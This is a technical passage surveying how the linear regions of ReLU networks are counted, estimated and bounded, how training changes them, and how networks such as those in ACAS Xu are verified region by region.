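Counting is easiest along a straight segment through input space. Qi and colleagues' algorithm starts with the whole segment as one interval and follows it through the network layer by layer. On each interval, a neuron's weighted sum has the form ps + q, where s is the position along the segment. If the point s = −q/p lies inside the interval, the algorithm cuts the interval there. It returns the number of intervals after the last layer.

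For two copies of T in a row, the algorithm starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The first layer cuts it at 0.5. On the left half, the second layer receives 2x, and one of its neurons switches where 2x = 0.5, which gives a cut at 0.25. On the right half, the second layer receives 2 − 2x, and the same neuron switches at 0.75, which brings the total to four intervals.

The amount of computation depends on how many intervals occur, and the number of inputs matters only in the first layer. Qi and colleagues could therefore apply the method to networks with as many as 384 neurons, in three layers of 128, using 200 random segments per run. The algorithm cuts a segment wherever a neuron switches, so it counts activation regions. Counting linear regions requires merging neighbouring intervals that have the same formula.

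The same idea works in higher dimensions, where an algorithm computes the cells that each new layer cuts the existing regions into. Stargalla and colleagues mention a 2023 method of this kind by Balestriero and LeCun. Each step is harder because the pieces are polyhedra with many sides instead of intervals with two ends.

### Searching the patterns with integer programming

Serra and colleagues were the first to count the regions of trained networks exactly. They describe the network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron with weighted sum z and output h, they add an auxiliary variable g, a switch s and these constraints:

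z = h − g

0 ≤ h ≤ M·s

0 ≤ g ≤ M·(1 − s)

s is 0 or 1

M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value z can take. If s = 1, then g must be 0, so h = z and z cannot be negative. If s = 0, then h must be 0 and z cannot be positive. A list of switch values that satisfies the constraints for all neurons is therefore an activation pattern. At z = 0 both values of s are allowed, which could cause double counting, so Serra and colleagues accept only solutions in which every neuron that is on has a strictly positive output.

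The solver first lets every switch s take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this program has no solution, neither does the original problem. Otherwise the solver picks one switch, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in the other, and continues with both. If setting a few switches leads to a contradiction, the solver discards every pattern that shares those values, just as symbolic execution can drop an infeasible path before the end of the program. Solvers normally stop once they have found a best solution, but Serra and colleagues use a method called one-tree, which continues the same search until it has collected all the patterns.

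M is easiest to choose when the inputs have known limits, as in images, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Serra and colleagues use these limits to calculate a separate M for each neuron, layer by layer. A smaller M makes the linear programs more restrictive, so the solver can discard more patterns early. Without limits on the inputs, no M covers every possible z. A large enough M still gives the right count, because there are finitely many regions and the solver has to find only one point in each.

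In one experiment, researchers used a computer with 40 processors to count the regions of 210 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs and 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. Counting was quickest for networks with 1 neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second, because a first layer that narrow leaves few regions to find. The median running time was about 62,000 times as long for networks with 11 neurons in each layer, and about 450,000 times as long for those with 19 in the first and 3 in the second.

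### Walking from region to region

Another family of algorithms starts in one region, moves to its neighbours and then to theirs, until no new regions turn up. Stargalla and colleagues list four of them, including one by Xu and colleagues and Reachable Polyhedral Marching, which Vincent and Schwager designed to analyse control systems that use neural networks. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, use these steps:

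1. Feed any input to the network and record its activation pattern.
2. Compute the N linear inequalities that define the region, one for each neuron.
3. For each neuron, determine whether its inequality forms a side of the region. To do this, loosen the inequality by 1, keep all the others, and solve a linear program that goes as far as possible in that direction. If the solution lies beyond the old limit, the inequality forms a side. Otherwise the other inequalities already imply it.
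4. For each side, flip that neuron's entry in the pattern. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side.
5. Add any new patterns to a queue, take the next one from it, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Flipping a single entry is enough because the neuron's output is 0 at the boundary whether it is on or off. The later neurons' weighted sums therefore do not jump there, and for almost all weights these neurons keep their states.

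For T, suppose the walk starts in the region x ≤ 0, where both neurons are off. The two neurons give the inequalities x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.5. Loosening the second to x ≤ 1.5 has no effect, because x still cannot exceed 0. Loosening the first to x ≤ 1 lets x reach 0.5, so x = 0 is a side of the region. The walk turns the first neuron on, then finds the region where both are on, and never tests the infeasible pattern "off, on".

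Symbolic execution tools that negate one constraint of a path condition work similarly, but they have to rerun the program to find the rest of the path, because in ordinary software a different branch outcome can lead to entirely different code. In a ReLU network, the whole new activation pattern is known immediately.

Each region requires one linear program per neuron. The largest networks that Gaines and Bi searched completely had five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons. These networks had about 5 million regions on average, so each required roughly 320 million linear programs. They also searched a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons that predicts house prices in California, but stopped after 8 million regions. They stopped at the same number for the last two layers of an image classifier, which had 128 neurons and received ten numbers from the earlier layers.

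Limiting the search to a box reduces the work because the algorithm can ignore regions outside it. Qi and colleagues did this for networks with three layers of 32 neurons, using a square for two inputs and a cube for three. *AffineLens* (2026) also presents a method for finding all regions in a bounded part of input space.

### Few neighbours, short routes and many regions

Gaines and Bi also studied the graph that such a walk explores. Its nodes are the regions, and an edge joins two regions that share a side. They proved that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs. This limit does not depend on the network's width or depth.

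For a single layer with two inputs, we can check the limit of 4 neighbours on average by counting. Each side belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of sides divided by the number of regions. Three lines in general position form nine sides and seven regions, which gives an average of 18/7, or about 2.6. One hundred lines form 10,000 sides and 5,051 regions, which gives an average of 3.96. To extend the result to deep networks, Gaines and Bi remove the bent hyperplanes one by one and count the regions and sides that disappear. In their largest networks with five inputs, the measured average was 9.8, compared with a limit of 10.

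An individual region can have more neighbours than this, but never more than N, because each neuron contributes at most one side. With 784 inputs, the limit on the average is 1,568, so N is already the lower limit for an image network with fewer than 1,568 neurons.

The second result is that in a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons, any region can be reached from any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries. This follows from the earlier bound for straight lines, since a segment between the two regions passes through at most that many pieces. Again, the bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons, it is 17^4 = 83,521, but Gaines and Bi estimate that the two regions furthest apart in their trained networks were only about 76 crossings apart with four inputs and 71 with five, even though the number of regions rose from about 620,000 to 5 million.

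The graph of regions can be very large even when each region has few neighbours and a short route connects any two regions. For example, in a single layer of 100 neurons that reads an image, all 2^100 patterns can be feasible. The neighbours of a pattern are then the 100 patterns that differ from it in one entry, and changing one entry at a time leads from any pattern to any other in at most 100 steps. The number of regions within reach grows very quickly with the number of steps, because each step offers a choice of 100 neurons and different choices lead to different regions. Short routes therefore don't help an algorithm that has to visit every region.

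The graph is useful for questions about a small neighbourhood. Starting from a given input, an algorithm can find the adjacent regions with N linear programs, even if the whole graph has 2^100 nodes.

### Estimating the number by repeated halving

Counting the regions does not require listing them. One could feed the network random inputs and count the different activation patterns, but this can easily miss small regions. Qi and colleagues cite a result that such sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding small regions as the input dimension grows.

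*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) instead adapts a technique for estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. It adds random parity constraints to the mixed-integer program. Each constraint requires, for example, that an odd number of neurons in a small random set be on. About half of the patterns satisfy each constraint, so ten constraints would leave about one pattern in 1,000. The number of constraints needed to eliminate every pattern therefore indicates how many there were.

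A single run can be misleading, so the algorithm repeats the process with new constraints and records how often at least one pattern survives j constraints. If this happens in clearly more than half of the runs, the network probably has more than 2^(j−1) activation regions. By Serra and Ramalingam's formula, this is at least 99.5% certain if at least one pattern survives in each of 28 runs.

Constraints on two neurons are quick to handle but give lower estimates than constraints on five. In both cases, the estimate is a valid lower bound with the stated probability. For an upper bound, Serra and Ramalingam refine the earlier formula of Serra and colleagues by examining the trained weights. Some neurons stay on or off for all permitted inputs, or throughout a region of the previous layers, so they make no cuts there. The refinement helps greatly when a layer is very narrow. For layers of 21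 neurons and 1 neuron, it closed 98% of the gap between the earlier bound and the exact count, but for two layers of 11 neurons it closed none.

In tests on the same networks with 22 hidden neurons, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting when there were many regions, and its estimates had similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts. For networks with fewer than about 4,000 regions, exact counting could be faster. The estimate is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't provide a list of regions or formulas to inspect.

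### Why no fast method works for every network

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the length of its input, which here is the list of weights and biases. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A computer can easily check such a choice, though finding one may be hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists.

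The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many choices make a formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would make all of these problems fast to solve. This is at least as demanding as NP-hardness, because knowing the number of solutions also settles whether there are any.

It is easy to determine whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. When regions are defined only by the function the network computes, an algorithm groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its two neurons produce two proper activation regions but only one linear region.

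Counting all the regions of such a network is #P-hard, however, under all six definitions. Zaslavsky's formula does not help, because it gives the number of cells only for hyperplanes in general position. For a network with three inputs that adds up ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₃) and ReLU(x₁ − x₃), the formula gives eight regions, but there are only six, one for each way of ordering three numbers. If x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₃, then x₁ > x₃ must also hold. With many inputs and only some of the pairs compared, such dependencies become hard to track. Stargalla and colleagues build on a 1986 proof by Linial that counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement is #P-hard. They turn any arrangement of hyperplanes through the origin into a network with one neuron per hyperplane and exactly as many regions as the arrangement has cells.

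With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to determine whether there is more than one region. This applies to the four definitions based on the function. Activation regions are different, since any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight produces two of them. The proof translates a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and each clause must hold. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and works as follows:

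- One first-layer neuron per clause outputs 1 if the inputs violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it.
- Four more first-layer neurons per variable measure how far that input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Without them, an input of ½ could count as half true and half false and satisfy clauses that contradict each other.
- The single neuron in the second layer starts from a small positive number, subtracts the violations and the distances, and applies ReLU.

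If some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, the output is positive near the corresponding point and 0 far away, so there are at least two regions. Otherwise the output is 0 everywhere and there is only one region. A fast way to detect a second region would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

The same construction shows that it is hard to tell whether two networks with at least two hidden layers compute the same function. Two networks compute the same function if their difference is 0 everywhere, and checking whether the network above is 0 everywhere again means solving the formula.

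Approximate counting is also hard for these four definitions. With three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues construct a network with n inputs that has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^n + 1 regions if it has a solution. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. For two hidden layers, they prove a slightly weaker result that still rules out approximation within a nearly exponential factor. Serra and Ramalingam's method is consistent with these results because it estimates activation regions and relies on an integer-programming solver that may take exponential time.

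A computer can count activation regions using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, although the time grows exponentially. It goes through all 2^N activation patterns in order, checks each with linear programs, and adds 1 to a counter whenever a pattern is feasible, reusing the same memory for every pattern. The same method works for proper activation regions.

For affine regions, the computer must avoid counting a formula twice, but a list of the formulas already found could be exponentially long. Stargalla and colleagues instead go through every formula whose coefficients are short enough to occur in the network. For each one, they search all patterns for a region that uses it. This is extremely slow but needs only polynomial memory. For convex regions, they do not know whether any algorithm is certain to finish, because there are infinitely many ways to divide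 the space into convex pieces.

All of these hardness results concern the worst case, so they rule out only an algorithm that is fast for every network. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas and were not trained on data. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether trained networks allow faster counting, which they consider possible because such networks seem to have fewer regions. However, having few regions does not by itself make counting easy, since some of the hard networks with two hidden layers have only one region, and the difficulty is proving that there is no second.

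## How many regions random and trained networks have

The folding constructions use weights set by hand, whereas a working network starts from random weights that training changes in small steps. Its number of regions therefore depends on how many the random weights produce and how training changes that number. In two papers from 2019, Hanin and Rolnick proved that, along lines and in low dimensions, random weights give far fewer regions than the maximum. They also found that training barely changes the number, although later counts show larger changes.

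### Random weights along a line

Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and to the number of neurons. This average depends little on how the neurons are divided into layers. Three layers of 64 neurons could in principle cut a line into 65^3 = 274,625 pieces, but in their experiments such networks produced only about 192.

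A neuron adds a boundary wherever the weighted sum of its inputs crosses a threshold, the negative of its bias. It adds many regions only if the sum crosses the threshold many times. This happens in the sawtooth network made of ten copies of T, where the tenth layer receives a function with 512 straight pieces that each run all the way between 0 and 1. The neuron with threshold 0.5 therefore cuts every piece in two. But the function needs a slope of 512 to move between 0 and 1 that often.

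Random weights rarely produce such slopes. Programmers usually draw a neuron's starting weights with a variance of 2 divided by its number of inputs, which keeps slopes at about the same size from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron's sum has slope 1 or −1 everywhere on a segment of length 1, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A sum that rises straight from 0 to 1 crosses the threshold once. A sum that zigzags between 0 and 1/512 in 512 pieces crosses it 512 times if the threshold lies in that band, but this has a 1 in 512 chance, so the average is also one crossing.

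To add many regions, a neuron therefore needs either a very steep input or a threshold exactly where the input oscillates. Random weights are unlikely to produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick think both are also hard to learn through training. On average, a neuron in the tenth layer adds about as many boundaries as one in the first.

### Random weights in a cube

The second theorem covers networks with d inputs. For any sufficiently large cube in input space, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

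(K·N)^d / d!

if there are at least as many neurons as inputs, and at most 2^N otherwise. K is a constant, and d! is the product 1 × 2 × … × d.

Apart from K, this is the earlier approximation for the total number of regions of a single layer with many more neurons than inputs. In a plane, that approximation is N²/2.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The weights and biases come from continuous distributions, and each bias stays random even when all the weights and other biases are known.
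- No bias is too likely to fall close to one particular value.
- On average, a neuron's weighted sum does not change too steeply with the input.
- No two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for these networks but have not proved it.

K depends on the second and third conditions, and depth can affect it through the third. With the usual starting weights, the limit on steepness grows with the sum of 1/width over all layers. This sum is 3/64, or about 0.05, for three layers of 64 neurons, but 5 for ten layers of two neurons. The bound is therefore independent of depth only when the layers' width is large compared with the number of layers.

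The theorem also limits only the average number of regions, so individual networks can have many more. The total is the same for almost all weights in a network with one hidden layer, but it varies when there are several layers. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that the effect of depth shows up in this variation.

The theorem also does not limit the number of regions in the whole input space. Multiplying all biases by 10 enlarges the pattern of regions tenfold in every direction, which leaves fewer regions in a given cube but the same number overall. Hanin and Rolnick expect the average total to be at most about N^d/d!. They support this with a heuristic argument and experiments but do not prove it.

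The theorem can also apply to trained networks, because random starting weights make the trained weights random. But training might make the slopes steeper or concentrate the biases, which would increase K. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

### What happens during training on handwritten digits

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The networks in their first paper reached 95 to 98% accuracy on test images. Along lines through the origin and a training image, each network began with about one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

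The second paper counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The number began near N²/2 for a network of N neurons, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons, and again dipped and recovered during training.

They also measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. For a single neuron, this distance is the size of its weighted sum, including the bias, divided by how steeply the sum changes with the input. The smallest result over all neurons is the distance to the nearest boundary. Averaged over 10,000 random points, it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for N = 192 neurons. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so some regions are far larger than others.

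The average distance first grew and then shrank. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network first learns general patterns, which need only large regions, and later fits smaller regions to individual examples. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, computed upper bounds on the number of regions in small spheres around images of the digits 0 and 4 that had been shrunk to 36 pixels. The bounds suggest that boundaries tend to move away from the training images.

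Recognising digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorise individual images. A network with three layers of 32 neurons then had slightly more regions along a line, but still roughly one per neuron. They also trained this architecture to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in a plane. These networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose more when there was more to memorise, except in the hardest case, where the network essentially failed to learn and the count did not rise. It never exceeded a small multiple of the starting value.

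### From a plane to all 784 dimensions

Lines and planes are thin slices of the space of images. For a single layer of 192 neurons in general position, Zaslavsky's formula gives the following number of regions in slices of increasing dimension:

| Dimensions of the slice | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 193 |
| 2 | 18,529 |
| 3 | 1,179,809 |
| 10 | about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| 192 or more | 2^192, about 6 × 10^57 |

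Three layers of 64 neurons also have roughly 192 regions on a line and 18,400 on a plane. The full input space has more dimensions than the network has neurons, so there the theorem gives only the bound 2^192, the number of all possible activation patterns. A single layer of 192 neurons with random weights reaches this bound.

The three-layer network may have fewer regions than that, because depth lowers the maximum when there are many inputs. But its first layer has 64 neurons and 784 inputs, so with random weights all 2^64 patterns of that layer are feasible, and the network has at least 1.8 × 10^19 activation regions. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

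With more neurons than inputs, the other formula, (K·N)^d/d!, applies, but it does not help much. For 784 inputs and K = 1, it falls below 2^N only once N reaches about 2,400 neurons, where both are around 10^720.

Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest that a deep network with two inputs typically has about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons, few enough for a computer to list. Networks that take images have too many inputs for a complete list to be possible, even without exponential growth from depth.

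### Paths that programs actually take

A dataset reaches only a tiny share of these regions. The 60,000 training images in MNIST can fall into at most 60,000 of them. Software engineers make the same distinction between the paths a program could take and those it takes on real inputs.

In *Efficient Path Profiling* (1996), Thomas Ball and James Larus introduced a low-overhead way to count how often a program takes each path. Their method gives every loop-free path through a routine its own number. In Watson and McCabe's fragment, for example, one could start from 0, add 2 if condition1 holds and add 1 if condition2 holds. The sum identifies the path, and the program increments that path's counter. Running the fragment on x = −5, x = 5 and x = 20 gives sums of 0, 2 and 3, while the counter for the infeasible path 1 stays at zero.

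On a standard set of benchmark programs, this counting added 31% to the running time on average. Runs on the benchmark's smaller training inputs covered most of the paths executed on its full inputs, so an engineer can use a record of past runs to predict much about which paths future runs will take.

Image networks probably reuse regions less often than programs reuse paths. If the nearest boundary is typically less than 0.01 away from an image, two different images will rarely share a region, so each new image is likely to follow a new path. Ball and Larus also counted paths within single routines and cut them at loops, whereas an activation pattern records every branch in the whole network. Two images with different overall patterns can still share the pattern of one layer.

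### Random labels can remove most regions

Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with random points and labels for longer and with more points. They also used three layers of 32 neurons, but counted only the regions in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. This explains at least part of the difference between their starting count of about 1,151 and Hanin and Rolnick's 4,608 for the whole plane. The table gives averages over five runs:

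| Training points | Start | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

The number of regions almost quadrupled with 500 points but fell by more than 96% with 10,000 points, although memorising more random labels should require more regions. Qi and colleagues call this drop expressivity saturation.

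The drop coincides with the network's failure to learn a useful boundary between the classes from 10,000 points. The network has only a little over 2,200 weights and biases, so it had little chance of memorising that many random labels. The results are therefore consistent with the upper bound of Hanin and Rolnick, who also saw no increase when learning failed, but they contradict the idea that training always leaves the count roughly unchanged.

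The size of the drop also depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues repeated the 5,000-point run with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. At epoch 10,000, plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions, compared with 452 for Adam, their usual optimiser. They count both as a collapse, but 962 is only 16% below the starting value. A different way of drawing the starting weights gave 579 regions.

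The standard deviation of the starting counts over the five runs is at most 3, which is surprisingly small for independently drawn networks. The runs may therefore cover only a narrow range of starting weights. Some boundaries may also have moved out of the square without disappearing.

With three inputs, Qi and colleagues counted the regions in a cube and trained for only 100 epochs:

| Training points | Three layers of 16 | Three layers of 32 |
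|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 868 | about 12,657 |
| 10,000 | 1,281 | 12,209 |
| 30,000 | 1,160 | 11,879 |
| 50,000 | 965 | 8,579 |
| 70,000 | 695 | 7,658 |
| 100,000 | 608 | 6,163 |

More random labels again led to fewer regions, but even the largest dataset removed only about half of them in the wider network. Adding a third input had a greater effect, raising the starting count for the same three layers of 32 neurons elevenfold, from 1,151 in the square to 12,657 in the cube.

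### Training without labels

The training objective can also change the count considerably. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared four such methods with three that use labels, on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. For each dataset, they used the same main network with every method and counted regions in a plane through three images.

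| Method | Uses labels | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy | Regions, FashionMNIST | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss | yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
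| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. The result that best fits this is SimCLR on MNIST, which had 4,297 regions at 83.5% accuracy, while SupCon, at an earlier stage of training, had about 7,200 at a similar accuracy. Elsewhere the self-supervised networks were also less accurate, so the comparison is less clear. MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST but was 17 percentage points less accurate. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to a network's performance.

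On FashionMNIST, the ordinary classifier ended with almost ten times as many regions as SimCLR. The counts also changed considerably during training, with SupCon's rising by 137% in the first ten epochs on MNIST. This is far from exponential growth, but more than the slight changes in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments on ordinary digit classifiers.

A sudden loss of regions can be an early warning that training is failing. Some self-supervised methods can fail by giving nearly the same output for every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl caused this failure in SimSiam by removing one of its components. After about 150 training steps, only about 5% of the original regions remained. The spread of the outputs, which is usually monitored to detect this failure, began to shrink steadily only around step 400.

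### Making a network use more regions

Training may not find a function with a given number of pieces even when the network could produce it. Qi and colleagues tested this with one-input functions whose number of pieces they knew. They trained networks with three layers of equal size and counted a run as successful if the error was at most 0.02 everywhere on a fine grid. For a function with four pieces, the theoretical minimum is two neurons, but the smallest network that succeeded had 108. For 16 pieces, the theoretical minimum is five neurons, and the smallest network that succeeded had 144. No network succeeded with 24 or 32 pieces, even the largest, which had 192 neurons.

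One remedy is to encourage boundaries near the data. A neuron's boundary is close to an input if its weighted sum there is close to zero, unless the sum changes very slowly around that input. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) therefore added a penalty for weighted sums far from zero in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*. They made the penalty strongest at the start of training, then reduced it so that later training would focus on the task.

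On 500 random points in a plane, the penalty increased the exact number of regions, and accuracy was higher in most epochs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, networks trained with the penalty learned faster at first but ended with similar or slightly higher accuracy. Wei and colleagues did not count the regions of these networks, which were too large. They saw the same faster start in a vision transformer, whose smooth activation function does not produce linear regions. The penalty may therefore help for reasons unrelated to regions.

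A stricter approach guarantees exponentially many regions from the start. Ordinary training has difficulty creating new regions because a small change to the weights often adds none. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum stays well above zero for all permitted inputs, a slight adjustment will not make it cross zero, so the optimiser receives no signal that a larger change would add a region.

*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* avoids this problem by building each layer around a tent function like T, but with a movable peak. For any peak position strictly between 0 and 1, the tent folds the whole interval onto itself, so a network with k such layers has 2^k regions. Training first moves only the peaks, and then can change all the weights.

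The sawtooth itself is of little use, so the network adds up the outputs of all its layers with shrinking weights. With T as the tent, for example,

x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

approaches x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Stopping after five tents gives 32 straight pieces and an error of at most 1/4,096. Moving the peaks changes the curve. A further rule sets the shrinking weights from the peaks, since otherwise the sum could become a jagged fractal.

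The paper tests this with five hidden layers of four neurons. The table gives the lowest mean squared error in 30 runs:

| Function on the interval from 0 to 1 | Usual random start | Start with 32 guaranteed regions |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10^−5 | 7.9 × 10^−8 |
| x^11 | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 8.9 × 10^−7 |
| quarter of a sine wave | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 5.1 × 10^−8 |
| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 6.8 × 10^−8 |

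The errors are between 25 and 900 times smaller. Part of the gain comes from the better starting point. For x³, a network that started with the 32 regions but skipped the first phase reached an error of 7.6 × 10^−7, about halfway between the other two on a logarithmic scale. The method also suits these targets particularly well, because each is a smooth curve that bends in only one direction. During the first phase, a few peak positions determine all 32 pieces, so the network cannot shape each piece separately.

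The method also extends to networks with many inputs, where small tent networks replace ordinary activation functions. In one test, tent networks replaced part of the final layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, which was then retrained on ImageNet. The modified network was more accurate early on, but both versions ended with about the same accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3%. The final accuracies may have been similar because classifying photographs does not require very precise boundaries between categories.

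## Proving properties region by region

Verifying a network means proving that it satisfies a given property for every input in a given set. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this if the set is infinite. However, the network's regions divide the set into finitely many parts, and the network computes a single affine function on each. When there are few enough regions to list, a proof can therefore handle them one at a time.

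### One linear program per region

A typical property is that output A exceeds output B for every input in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input number. Within one region, A and B are affine functions of the input, so A − B is too. Linear inequalities define both the region and the box. A linear program can therefore find the smallest value of A − B where the region and the box overlap. If this value is positive, the property holds there. Otherwise the linear program returns an input that violates the property. If every region passes, the property holds on the whole box.

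For T, suppose we want to prove that T(x) ≤ 1 for all x between −1 and 1. Three regions lie in this range, and we maximise T on each:

| Part of the range | Formula | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 2x | 1, at x = 0.5 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2 − 2x | 1, at x = 0.5 |

None of the three values exceeds 1, so the bound holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If we had claimed that T(x) ≤ 0.9, the second linear program would have returned the counterexample x = 0.5.

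Proving a property region by region is much like symbolic execution, where a tool checks an assertion at the end of each program path. Since a ReLU network has no loops, a complete check is always possible in principle.

### Reusing a list of feasible patterns

A network's feasible activation patterns are the same whatever property is being verified, so Böing and colleagues list the patterns first and then check each property on them.

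To build the list, they add one layer at a time and immediately drop every partial pattern that no input can produce. If ten neurons are still to come, dropping one partial pattern rules out 1,024 complete ones. They tested this on a server with 72 processors:

| Network | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ReLUs | Write out all patterns, then check them | unfinished after 5 days |
| 19 ReLUs | Check after each layer | 5 hours |
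| 19 ReLUs | Check after each layer, in parallel | 50 minutes |
| 38 ReLUs | Check after each layer, in parallel | 15 hours |
| 38 ReLUs | Check one property on the finished list | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| 38 ReLUs | Check the same property with the solver MathSAT, without a list | 43 minutes |
| 38 ReLUs | Check the same property with the solver Z3, without a list | 5.9 days |

The smaller network has 2^19 = 524,288 patterns. If about 1% of them are feasible, as Böing and colleagues report for their tests, the list has only about 5,000 entries. The same share is very unlikely to apply to the larger network, because 1% of 2^38 is 2.7 billion patterns, and checking them in under six minutes would require more than 8 million checks per second.

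Compared with Z3, the list saves time overall even if only one property is checked. Compared with MathSAT, it saves about 38 minutes per property, so it takes 24 properties to make up for the 15 hours spent building the list, assuming that they all take about as long as the one tested. A list is therefore worthwhile for a small network that has to satisfy many requirements, but not for a single question that a good solver can answer directly.

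### Aircraft with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a flight-tested system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers compressed a 2-gigabyte lookup table into 45 neural networks totaling 3 megabytes. The compression is not exact, so engineers have to check that the networks still give sensible advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs each correspond to one possible piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest output.

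*Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) describes one of the ten standard properties: the system must recommend a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The property applies to a box of inputs, with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and limits on the heading and the two speeds. The network violates the property if, anywhere in this box, "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five outputs or is tied for lowest.

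With 300 neurons there are 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, follow only the paths that inputs in the box can take. They push the whole box through the network, neuron by neuron, and split it when a neuron can be both on and off. To describe each piece they use a star set, which consists of all points

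c + Gα, where α satisfies the linear inequalities P

At the start, α is the input and P describes the box. The next layer's weighted sums change only the vector c and the matrix G. If a neuron is undecided, the algorithm copies the star set, adds the condition z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second copy. P corresponds to the path condition in symbolic execution, and c + Gα corresponds to the table of symbolic values. For ACAS Xu, α has only five entries, even though each layer has 50 neurons.

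For T on the range from −1 to 1, the first neuron splits the range at 0. The second neuron is always off on the left piece and splits the right piece at 0.5. The algorithm finds the three regions in the table above without exploring the infeasible fourth pattern.

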